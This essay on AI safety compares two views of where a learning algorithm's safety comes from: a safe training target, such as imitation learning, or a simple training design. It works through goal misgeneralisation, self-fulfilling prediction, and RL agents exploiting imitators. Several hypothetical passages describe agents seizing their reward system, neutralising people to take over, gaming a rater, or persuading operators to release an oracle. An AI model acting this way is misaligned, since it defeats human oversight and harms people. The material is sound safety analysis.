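# Does a learning algorithm's safety come from its objective or from the simplicity of its design?

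## The parts of a learning algorithm and what it means to call one safe

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer program by search. To get software that distinguishes dogs from cats, or predicts which article a reader will click, a programmer chooses a broad family of possible programs, collects examples, and chooses a scoring method, instead of writing the rules directly. The programmer then runs a second program that searches the family for one that scores well. Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, describes this as "searching over computer programs".

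The program that training produces can behave in ways nobody wanted, and AI safety researchers disagree about which part of the process to worry about. Some focus on the score and argue that if the best-scoring behaviour is harmless, a more powerful search only brings the program closer to something harmless. Others focus on the search and suspect that ordinary training is harmless largely because it is simple, and that a more elaborate version could stop being harmless even with the same score. Judging either claim requires distinguishing the parts of a learning algorithm and defining "safe".

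### One curve, fitted twice

An example dataset has seven points. The inputs are the whole numbers from −3 to 3, and each output is the square of its input: 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, 9. The task is to predict the output from the input.

The *training objective* is the rule for scoring behaviour during training, either a loss to lower or a reward to raise. Here it is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the right answers. The *architecture* is the form of the model, and it determines which functions the model can represent. A straight line, y = ax + b, is about the simplest architecture, and a and b are its parameters. The *optimiser* is the procedure that searches for parameter values that score well. The trained model is the result of this search, in this case the line with particular numbers for a and b.

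Gradient descent is the standard optimiser. Suppose it starts at a = 1 and b = 0, where the loss is 32. It calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter went up a little. Here the gradient is +8 for a and −8 for b, so a should fall and b should rise. A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, and the loss drops to 22.4. More such steps lead towards a = 0 and b = 4, a flat line with a loss of 12. For these seven points the loss works out as 12 + (b − 4)² + 4a², so no optimiser can get the loss below 12 with an architecture that only allows straight lines.

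A small neural network can do better on the same points. Each of its hidden units multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. With the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, each unit adds at most one bend, so the network's graph is a chain of straight pieces. Gradient descent still works, but there may now be hundreds of parameters, or billions in a large language model. Backpropagation makes this practical by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer, which gives the rate of change for every parameter in one pass. The crude alternative, as Cotra points out, is to try random changes and keep the best one, which takes far too much computation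 when there are billions of parameters.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, used this same curve to measure what the data, the architecture and the optimiser each contribute. They fitted x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks of twelve hidden units. As they raised the number of data points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, the most that the architecture allows, so nearly all of the improvement came from putting the bends in better places. In a separate measurement across eight network widths, the trained networks had errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest error possible with that many straight pieces, so training did not find the best function that the architecture could represent. Because a trained model can fall well short of the behaviour that would score best under the training objective,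 this report gives that behaviour a separate name, the *optimisation target*.

### What the score leaves open

Any function that passes through all seven points has a perfect score. There are infinitely many of these, and they disagree everywhere else.

Rocha and colleagues show how much room this leaves. They trained three networks of 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, with the same optimiser, and changed only the activation function. All three fitted the curve almost exactly inside the training range. Outside it they went separate ways:

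- The ReLU network carries on in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 where the true value is 36.
- A network built from sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- With GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is standard in the networks behind language models, the predictions stayed closest to the parabola as far as x = 6. At x = 200, though, a GELU network of this kind returned about 1,100 where the answer is 40,000.

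These networks had nearly the same score, and the difference between them came from *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of deep networks, which tend to build complicated functions by composing simpler ones. A bias can be a hard limit, as with the straight line, or a mild preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that large networks generalise as well as they do in large part because they combine a very flexible family of functions with a mild preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

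The optimiser contributes to the bias too. A ReLU network has finitely many straight pieces, so its architecture alone guarantees that its predictions eventually become straight, though perhaps only far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent: along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant at a rate inversely proportional to the distance. The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became straight almost as soon as the input left the training range.

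A *distributional shift* is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and those it receives in use. Asking the network about x = 6 is a simple example. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a more practical one, in which a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is used in snow.

### Other kinds of training, and an assumption they often share

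Fitting the curve is an instance of *supervised learning*, in which every example comes with a right answer and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives rewards instead of right answers to copy. The training objective is normally the total reward over a period of time, so an action can earn credit for effects that arrive much later.

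*Evolutionary search* is an optimiser rather than a kind of training, and it can be used for either kind. It keeps a population of models, scores each one, discards the worst and makes randomly altered copies of the best. It needs only the scores, not a gradient.

Evolutionary search often runs as an *outer loop* around gradient descent, selecting among whole training runs, models or settings by their results. A researcher who trains five networks and keeps the best one is running an outer loop by hand. Population-based training automates this. In the version that Krueger and colleagues describe, several learners train in parallel by gradient descent. At regular intervals, the procedure overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, including their parameters, and then randomly perturbs every learner's settings, such as the size of the gradient step.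 The loss stays the same, but results now count over a longer period, because a learner is kept or overwritten according to its score after many steps.

Whether that matters depends on whether the examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same source and none depends on the others or on the learner's earlier outputs. The seven points satisfy this assumption. If a model predicts 10 for the input 3, the 9 in the data does not change. A system that recommends news may well violate the assumption. Such a system can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by changing who reads and what they like until the readers are easier to predict, as Krueger and colleagues note, and a measure of accuracy does not distinguish the two.

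They also separate two questions that the word "incentive" tends to run together: whether a behaviour would improve the score, and whether the learner, with enough capacity and experience, would learn it. Driving away unpredictable readers may improve accuracy next month, but a procedure that adjusts the model only for its error on the present reader cannot credit the behaviour for that improvement. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden". The second question is the one that matters for safety, so here a behaviour has an *incentive* under a given training process if that process tends to strengthen it.

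### Three things that "safe" can mean

People call a learning algorithm safe on at least three different grounds.

1. *No incentive for harm.* The training process does not reward the harmful behaviour. This is a claim about the process, and one can argue for it before anybody has trained anything.
2. *Safe on familiar inputs.* The trained model does not show the behaviour on inputs like those in training. The usual check is to hold back some of the data and test the model on it afterwards.
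3. *Safe in every use.* The model does not show the behaviour wherever people put it to work, including in situations that nobody thought of.

The absence of an incentive does not guarantee safety in every use, as the curve shows. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Suppose a car relies on the ReLU network to decide when to brake, with x as the scaled speed. Training never rewarded an underestimate, because every underestimate raised the loss, and the errors are negligible on held-back speeds inside the training range. But at twice the highest speed in the data, the network gives 27 when the car needs 36, so the car starts to brake with three quarters of the distance it requires.

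Reinforcement learning has a well-known case of the same gap. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. Running past a coin had never come up in training, so training had neither rewarded nor penalised it. This case is more worrying than the car because the agent kept its skill in the unfamiliar situation but used it to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

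More varied data narrows the gap. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then collected coins placed anywhere. This is encouraging, but it worked because the experimenters already knew which feature to vary.

Rewarding a behaviour in training also doesn't guarantee that the learner will pick it up. Krueger and colleagues point out that the learner may lack the capacity or data, or may miss the behaviour by chance. They also warn that removing an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

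### The two positions

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the view that a harmless target makes a system safe. They discuss the *imitation learner*, a system trained to predict what a demonstrator would do and to act on that prediction. They consider the risk that an AI takes total control of humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. No human has ever done that, so a system that did it would be a poor imitation of a human. Cohen and Hutter write that in this kind of training "powerful forces of optimization are seeking a target that is fundamentally existentially safe". In their argument, stronger optimisation makes the imitation closer and so takes the system further from the catastrophe. They trust arguments that do not depend on the architecture much more than those that do, because nobody knows exactly what future systems will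 look like.

The view requires a *safe target*, meaning an optimisation target that would not cause the harm in question if the system reached it exactly. Its defenders do not think that optimisation is good in general. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement learners that plan over the long term as a serious danger, because their training makes them as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. A target can also be safe with respect to one harm but not another. Perfect imitation of humans may rule out taking over the world, but it does not rule out lying, which humans do all the time.

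As an argument that training does not reward the catastrophe, this seems to me hard to fault.

 

Extending the argument to safety in every use requires the further premise that an advanced learner will keep imitating well in situations unlike its training data. Cohen and Hutter think this is likely. The braking car shows that a good score does not guarantee it, but the CoinRun replication suggests that broad data helps, and a large record of human behaviour is much broader than seven points on a curve.

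The rival view starts from the apparent harmlessness of ordinary supervised learning. Krueger (2019) gave an early statement of it in a LessWrong comment under his post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. He describes a common intuition that supervised learning by gradient descent is quite safe because it "doesn't have any built-in incentive to influence the world" and only improves performance on the present input, a property he calls myopia. Krueger grants that the intuition has some validity but worries that it creates false confidence, since such systems may still behave as if they sought to influence the world. He writes that whether they do depends on the task and, he later added, on other details of the learning algorithm, such as outer loops and the choice of model.

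On this view, the harmlessness comes from the plain training loop and can disappear when engineers make the loop more elaborate. Krueger and colleagues later reported that adding an outer loop can completely change a learner's behaviour without changing the loss or reward, though they showed this most clearly in deliberately tiny test problems. A more elaborate model raises a separate concern. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that a trained network may itself come to contain a search process with its own goal, a *learned optimiser*, and that the training procedure's safety properties may not carry over to this optimiser.

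The two views conflict less often than one might expect. For example, an engineer might add population-based training to a news recommender that has run harmlessly for a year, without changing its training objective. Krueger's argument gives her a reason to test the system again from scratch. Cohen and Hutter's argument gives her no reassurance, because it doesn't apply to a system that can change its readers. The most accurate behaviour for such a system may include changing them, so accuracy was not a safe objective even before she added population-based training.

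## The argument that a safe target is enough

Cohen and Hutter published their case for imitation learning in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, and a preprint had been online since at least April 2024. Most of the article answers six objections from other researchers. Broken into steps, the positive argument runs:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did so would accept human extinction.
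2. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
4. So an advanced imitation learner will very probably not do this.

Cohen and Hutter offer no experimental support, so the conclusion depends entirely on these steps. It also doesn't cover a system that takes control and keeps people alive as its subjects, although no human has done that either.

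### What better optimisation does to each kind of learner

An imitation learner assigns a probability to each action a person might take next. Training usually scores these probabilities by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the person did. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people take each action, so exact imitation is the optimisation target.

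Suppose a half-trained imitator plans further ahead, and more ruthlessly, than the people in its training data. It then assigns too little probability to what those people did, which raises its loss, so more training should correct the error. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make such corrections whenever a small change would explain the data better.

They also discuss an old objection to worries about AI, that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be able to work out what people want from it. They think the objection fails for reinforcement learners, which may know what people want but choose their actions based on reward. The objection is stronger against worries about imitators, which choose their actions based on what people would do.

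Greater ability can make a reward maximiser more likely to cause harm. Suppose an office assistant receives a rating between 0 and 1 every day for 1,000 days, and chooses the plan with the highest expected total. Honest work earns 0.8 a day, or 800 altogether. The assistant could instead try to seize the rating system. If it succeeds, it gets 1 every day, for a total of 1,000. If it fails, its operators switch it off and it gets nothing. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt has an expected total of 100, so honest work is the better plan. But if the assistant becomes able enough to raise that chance to 95%, the expected total rises to 950, and seizing the system becomes the better plan even though the assistant's objective hasn't changed.

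Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why it is hard to prevent reward tampering by telling the agent what the reward stands for. If high ratings have always followed good work, then "the goal is good work" and "the goal is a high rating" fit the agent's history equally well. Similarly, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training levels in CoinRun. No later observation can refute the second reading of the ratings, because an agent that tampers with the rating does receive a high one.

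*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes how an agent could go well beyond falsifying a rating. It could take over the world, neutralise everyone who might stop it, and then set its own reward to the maximum. The University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. The 2022 paper reaches its conclusion only under certain assumptions, and it discusses imitation learning, with reservations, as a possible way round the problem.

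These arguments concern agents that plan ahead to maximise reward. If seizing the rating system took a month, an assistant that maximised only today's rating would have no reason to begin.

### People in unusual positions

In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but disputed the first step. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. We have "zero data" on what a person would do with that much power, so history gives us little reason to expect an imitator with that power to show restraint.

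Barnett is right about the history, but it weakens the argument less than it might seem. An exact imitation of an ambitious person would have the person's limits as well as the ambition, so it would make the kind of plans people make, and those plans would fail as people's have. Barnett thinks imitation is safe for a similar reason, since he doubts that it would give AI systems godlike powers.

If an imitator's safety comes from its limited ability, anything that adds ability can weaken that safety, even if the imitation itself stays the same. Faster hardware, access to other computers and a large number of copies could all do this.

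Vasco Grilo, who had posted the preprint, argued that extra wealth matters less the more one has, so a person with $10 million would have little desire to take risks to reach $10 trillion. He added that people usually gain power gradually, and he expected a good imitator to do the same. Barnett replied that many people would take the $10 trillion if they could, and that he would be surprised if the share were below 10%. Their views on extinction were closer. Barnett was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want it, but he stressed that this is an extrapolation.

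The catastrophe requires both control and extinction, so Cohen and Hutter's argument can hold even if many people would seize control given the chance. But the argument is then less comforting, because it doesn't rule out an imitator that becomes a tyrant.

Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people actively want human extinction, or at least the death of a large part of humanity. A system that imitated them would not have a safe target. Grilo answered that such groups will not train the most powerful models, which are very expensive. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about extremist developers, but an ordinary developer's training data may also include extremists' writings. Given the first half of an extremist's manifesto, a good imitator will write the second half as the extremist would. Whether the target is safe therefore depends on whom the system imitates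 and in what context.

### Many fast copies

Cohen and Hutter compare the system with a single human, but a company could run thousands of copies of an imitator. If it ran 10,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person, they would do as much work in one day as one person could do in nearly 1,400 years.

A group that size can do things that no individual can. Human groups also have a less reassuring record than individuals, since armies and governments have conquered whole peoples, though none has conquered humanity. So even if each copy perfectly imitated a decent person, the group could still do harm. The copies would also be in a position that no human has ever been in, surrounded by thousands of versions of themselves and working much faster than everyone else.

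Grilo expected that having many imitators would help, because the others would limit what any one of them could do. This is plausible if different companies train different imitators, but less so if the imitators are copies of one model, because an input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others, including any that check the work.

### The arithmetic of near misses

Large numbers also turn rare errors into regular events. Suppose a model gives a total probability q to actions that no human would take, and is otherwise exact. To make room for these actions, it has to multiply the probability of every human action by 1 − q. Whatever the person does, the model's loss is then higher than a perfect imitator's by

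−ln(1 − q),

which is almost exactly q when q is small.

If q = 0.000001, the excess loss is about one millionth, which is far too small to notice. If the loss typically varies by about 2 from one action to the next, a test on a million human actions measures the average loss with a standard error of 0.002, which is 2,000 times the excess. Comparing the model with a perfect imitator would reveal the difference, but nobody has one. Yet if the model then takes a billion actions, about 1,000 will be ones that no human would take.

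The loss misses these errors because it measures how well the model predicts people, and people never take the actions in question. This can be stated precisely using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Its value depends on whose actions one averages over. Here it is −ln(1 − q), the same tiny number as before, when averaged over human actions, but infinite when averaged over the model's actions, because the model sometimes takes actions that people have zero probability of taking. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that one can typically expect training to make only the divergence averaged over human actions small.

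A thousand non-human actions may all be harmless. Most might be garbled words or pointless clicks. A takeover would need a long series of actions that fit together. If non-human actions occurred independently, the chance of two in a row at any given point would be one in a trillion.

But errors don't have to be independent. Suppose the billion actions consist of a million tasks with 1,000 actions each, and compare two imitators:

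| | Scattered errors | One connected departure |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being non-human | Each task has a one-in-a-million chance of being non-human from start to finish |
| Expected non-human actions in a billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Excess loss per task | About 0.001 | About 0.000001 |

Both patterns produce the same number of non-human actions, but the connected departure, which is more worrying, adds only a thousandth as much to the log loss.

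This doesn't mean that training is likely to produce such a departure, or that the departure would be a competent plan for doing harm. Something in the training process would have to create that plan. A learned optimiser might, but in most of their six replies Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitation learner is unlikely to contain one that could take over its behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that training uses log loss on a fixed record of what people did. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers systems that cannot match human behaviour exactly, or even come measurably close. He argues that what such a system does depends on how it approximates the objective it cannot meet. One obvious fallback is to maximise a rater's score of how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano calls falling back on maximisation sensible but wants to avoid some of its problems. In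 Cohen and Hutter's terms, the fallback replaces imitation with a reward, and a system might be able to raise the score by misleading the rater.

### Situations that the data do not cover

The average loss is even less informative about situations that are rare in the training data. Suppose one situation makes up a billionth of the data, and the model gives half its probability there to actions that no human would take. This adds only 0.0000000007 to the average loss, and it would add nothing if the situation never occurred in the data.

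One might hope that a sufficiently good learner would work out what people would do in such situations anyway. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that even an ideal learner has trouble with this. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data, and predicts with the weighted average. Consider two such hypotheses:

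- The demonstrator always acts like an ordinary person.
- The demonstrator acts like an ordinary person until the first time she controls a national power grid, and then follows some other rule.

Until somebody in the data controls a power grid, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so their relative weight depends only on the prior, however much other data there is. The prior favours short programs and halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of code. If the second hypothesis needs 20 more bits than the first, it has about one millionth of the first one's weight. With 40 more bits, it has about one trillionth.

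The researchers doubt that more data would help, because they expect simple but unprecedented events to keep turning up. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator would very probably not cause the catastrophe, since a probability of one in a million is still small. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal learner is unrealistic. A rule such as "search for the plan that brings the most reward" may be short, but carrying it out could take far more computation than a real network has.

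The danger grows when developers use the imitator as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They often add a penalty or limit that keeps the new agent close to the imitator, as measured by the KL divergence averaged over the agent's actions. If the imitator gives a course of action a probability of one in a million, the agent can adopt it with certainty, which gives a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. A reward maximiser searches for such options, whereas sampling from the imitator does not.

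Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, a language model that predicts text. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over each conversation to 10 or 20.

With a KL limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added little after that. With a limit of 10, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

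With a KL divergence of 10 from Mixtral, an agent can adopt a course of action to which Mixtral assigns a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral overestimated the probability of a silent teacher, and the agent learned to exploit that error through reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching above that of the agent with a KL limit of 20 in 88.7% of transcript comparisons.

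The experiment used only a handful of trained agents, and an unresponsive teacher is far less serious than a catastrophe. But it does show that a reward maximiser can exploit an imitator's small errors while staying formally close to the imitator. The researchers also propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

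### Whether anyone would build a pure imitator

A safe design helps only if people use it. Barnett pointed out that limiting an AI system's capabilities can make it safe in countless ways, but he thought it unsound to rely on such limits in the long run. A company that wants a system to outperform human experts has an obvious reason to reward it for results instead of for resembling people.

An imitator that did a competent person's work quickly and cheaply would still be very valuable commercially, even if it never had an idea that a person could not have had. Some researchers also want imitation to play a larger part in AI. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues for a theory of agency in which purposeful behaviour comes from inference instead of reward maximisation. This theoretical proposal does not show that imitators can compete with reinforcement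 learners in practice.

Leading developers have already combined prediction and reinforcement learning. In his reply to Miller, Grilo assumed the leading models are imitating most humans, "as they seem to be now". But in the same year, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to the predictive model and does not automatically extend to the product developers make from it.

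Cohen and Hutter conclude from their distinction that regulators should restrict the spread of long-term planning agents without placing the same burden on imitation learners. To follow this advice, regulators would have to decide how much reinforcement learning a company may add to an imitator before the stricter rules apply.

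## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes a record of human behaviour that the imitator cannot alter. Many useful predictors lack such a record, because people act on the prediction before the outcome occurs. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's complaint about automated credit scores. A bad score raises the cost of borrowing, which makes the borrower more likely to become insolvent. The insolvency then counts as evidence that the score was accurate.

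Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* imagines the problem on a much larger scale, with a machine that forecasts whatever people ask about. An intern points out that people will trade and vote based on its forecasts, so stocks will rise or fall as it predicts. Either forecast would be correct, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the machine gives. The intern's boss suggests choosing at random, but the intern objects that the fate of nations would then depend on a coin toss.

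### Several meanings of "accurate"

Unlike the answers on the seven-point curve, the right answer can depend on the prediction once people react to it.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with fictional companies. If nobody hears a forecast, a company earns its base profit. If investors and customers hear one, the company earns 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a base profit of 6, a forecast of 6 is correct if it stays secret, but publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only published forecast that comes true is 10.5, the solution of p = 4.2 + 0.6p. A prediction that remains correct after people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

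The stock market in Demski's story has at least two fixed points, but some situations have none. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the model predicts anything above 70%, the patient gets the extra care and the true chance is 20%. If it predicts 70% or less, the patient doesn't get the extra care and the true chance is 90%, so no prediction is right.

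A prediction of exactly 70% still has the lowest average log loss, at 0.44, compared with 1.47 for a prediction of 20% and 1.86 for 90%. It is the highest prediction that doesn't trigger the extra care, so nine in ten of these patients die. If the hospital scores the model on what happens after doctors have seen its predictions, optimising that score favours a false prediction that causes deaths.

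Predictors can also improve their scores by making outcomes more certain. An honest forecast of a fair coin flip has an average log loss of 0.69, while an honest forecast of an event with a 99% chance has an average loss of 0.06. This difference does no harm when the predictor can't affect the event, but when it can, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Hudson notes that dead people are more predictable than living ones, so a predictor that could cause deaths might improve its score by doing so.

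### A learner that drifts without trying to

These examples show which predictions would score well, but not whether a learner would find them. Vanessa Kosoy's comment on John_Maxwell's post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) gives a simple model of how a learner might arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction.

In each round the learner predicts A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1%. If it predicts B, B always happens. The learner assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome, so it estimates a single number, the share of outcomes that are B, and predicts B that often. Kosoy has it sample like this because Predict-O-Matic must forecast things like whole speeches. The most probable speech would be very unlike a typical one, and a list of probabilities for every possible speech would be impossibly long.

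Suppose the learner predicts B with frequency f while it collects a large batch of outcomes. B happens every time the learner predicts it, and also in 1% of the other rounds, so the frequency of B in the batch is

f′ = f + 0.01(1 − f).

The learner then refits its estimate to the new batch and predicts B with frequency f′. Each refit reduces the share of A by 1%, because 1 − f′ = 0.99(1 − f). Starting from f = 0.5, the learner predicts B about 82% of the time after 100 refits and 99.7% of the time after 500, and this frequency approaches 100% as the refits continue.

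This could matter if, for example, A means "this bank will survive the year", B means "this bank will fail", and each round concerns a different bank. A forecast of failure starts a run on the bank. The learner begins by predicting failure for 1% of banks, which is the failure rate among banks it predicts will survive. After 100 refits it predicts failure for about 64% of banks, and they all fail. Nearly all of them would have survived if the learner had predicted survival.

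No part of this learner seeks the result. It has one parameter, no picture of itself and no plan, and it never compares the consequences of predicting A with those of predicting B. (A procedure that searched for the lowest loss after deployment would be a different learner.)

The speed of the drift depends heavily on how the learner treats old data. Kosoy's claim concerns a Bayesian learner that keeps all its evidence, and she sketches a proof that it too ends up always predicting B. But if a learner averages over its whole history, each new outcome moves the average less than the one before. After n outcomes, the expected share of A is roughly proportional to n^(−0.01), so halving that share takes about 2^100 times as much data. Such a learner would never drift far in practice, while one that refits to recent outcomes could do real damage within 100 updates.

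### What makes a prediction fulfil itself

In his reply to Demski's story, John_Maxwell argued that a predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because machine learning systems treat data about themselves like any other data. Predict-O-Matic's model of the world might include a machine that makes good forecasts, without identifying that machine as Predict-O-Matic.

He compared this with a stock analyst who believes a company will still be overvalued in a month. Before she publishes, she realises her column will make investors sell, so she looks for a column that will remain true after people have read it. Ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra search. A predictor also can't use its own answer as an input while still working it out.

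Evan Hubinger, who had led the work on learned optimisers, disagreed. If the data force a model to represent its own forecasting, the model could hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its knowledge of the world. Training favours simple models, so he expected one piece of machinery to do both jobs, which would give the model a working idea of itself. John_Maxwell replied that a model could reuse its machinery without recognising itself, just as a person can assume that all staplers work alike without concluding that they are all the same stapler. The two did not agree, and neither had experimental evidence.

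Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on the training data. He agreed a predictor trained on a fixed record and then frozen would probably behave as the post described. But a company might let the predictor make forecasts about the real world, wait for the outcomes and then calculate the loss. Models whose forecasts come true would score better, so he expected training to favour models that find self-fulfilling answers. John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. Finnveden answered that the company might believe it was doing ordinary supervised learning.

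Finnveden was most confident about an algorithm that tries random changes until something works. He acknowledged that gradient descent is more complicated because it calculates each step as if the data would stay the same.

Demski described a case that requires no search for self-fulfilling answers. In it, a woman often asks the machine what she will do next, and tends to do whatever it predicts. The early forecasts make her behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns these regularities, especially the forecasts that work well as suggestions, and her behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski called this optimisation by the machine and the person together. He also warned that a system that doesn't look for fixed points may reach one anyway, or may go on giving inconsistent answers forever, as the hospital's model would.

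Kosoy's learner supports Demski's view here. It drifts to a self-fulfilling prediction without self-awareness or a search, but it needs live outcomes that its predictions can affect. If it trained repeatedly on one fixed record, its estimate would not change.

Hudson lists one route to manipulative prediction in which a model trained only on a fixed record may generalise unexpectedly once it is deployed and can affect outcomes. In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell suggested that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough to produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

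A commenter called Bunthut had described how a rough belief of this kind might work. Suppose the model believes that "the metal box on the desk" makes self-fulfilling prophecies that maximise the number of paperclips. Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer depends on how well he protects them, which depends on the box's prediction. Less secure records would mean more paper and so more paperclips, so the model concludes that the box will give the lowest probability that would still be accurate once the owner had heard it. The model gives that number as its own answer, and is correct, without having to recognise that it is the box. The example is coherent, but it doesn't explain how a model would come to hold such an odd belief.

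### Training on answers that are already fixed

The simplest repair is to train only on outcomes that the prediction cannot change. *Postdiction* means guessing a hidden answer that is already fixed. A language model does this when it guesses the next word of an article written years ago. If it guesses "rise" and the next word is "fall", the guess doesn't change the article, so changing the world doesn't lower the loss on that example.

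This stops a guess from influencing its own training answer, provided that the stored answer is secure. How much a learner could gain by corrupting the stored answer depends partly on the optimiser. The finished model can still influence the people who use it. For example, publishing a forecast from a model trained only on past bank failures can start a run on a bank.

Predictions can also affect later training data. In the earlier example of the company with a base profit of 6, a model trained on old records forecasts 6, and after publication the company earns 7.8. Next year's model trains on that figure and forecasts 7.8, which leads to a profit of 8.88. The next forecast leads to about 9.53, and the profits approach 10.5. Each model guessed answers that were already fixed when its training began, so each training run was pure postdiction. The feedback passed from one run to the next through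 the data. To prevent it, the developers would have to leave out the outcomes that earlier forecasts affected, or correct for the effect.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A company that wants forecasts of new events can't rely entirely on old records. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle* for such forecasts. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and this one can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

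Each question has a small chance of an "erasure". If one occurs, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic scorer rewards the oracle for its accuracy once the real outcome is known. Otherwise, the operators end the episode with a reward of zero before reading the answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and E the erasure. If the scorer uses the negative squared error, −(F − o)², the oracle's expected reward is

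−P(E) × [variance of F given E + (mean of F given E − o)²].

When an erasure occurs, nobody has read o, so o cannot affect F. The oracle can change only the last term, and its best answer is the mean of F in a world where nobody sees its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle for a very pessimistic case. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would get the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement, and at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by giving it, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read the answer, the episode is over before they see it.

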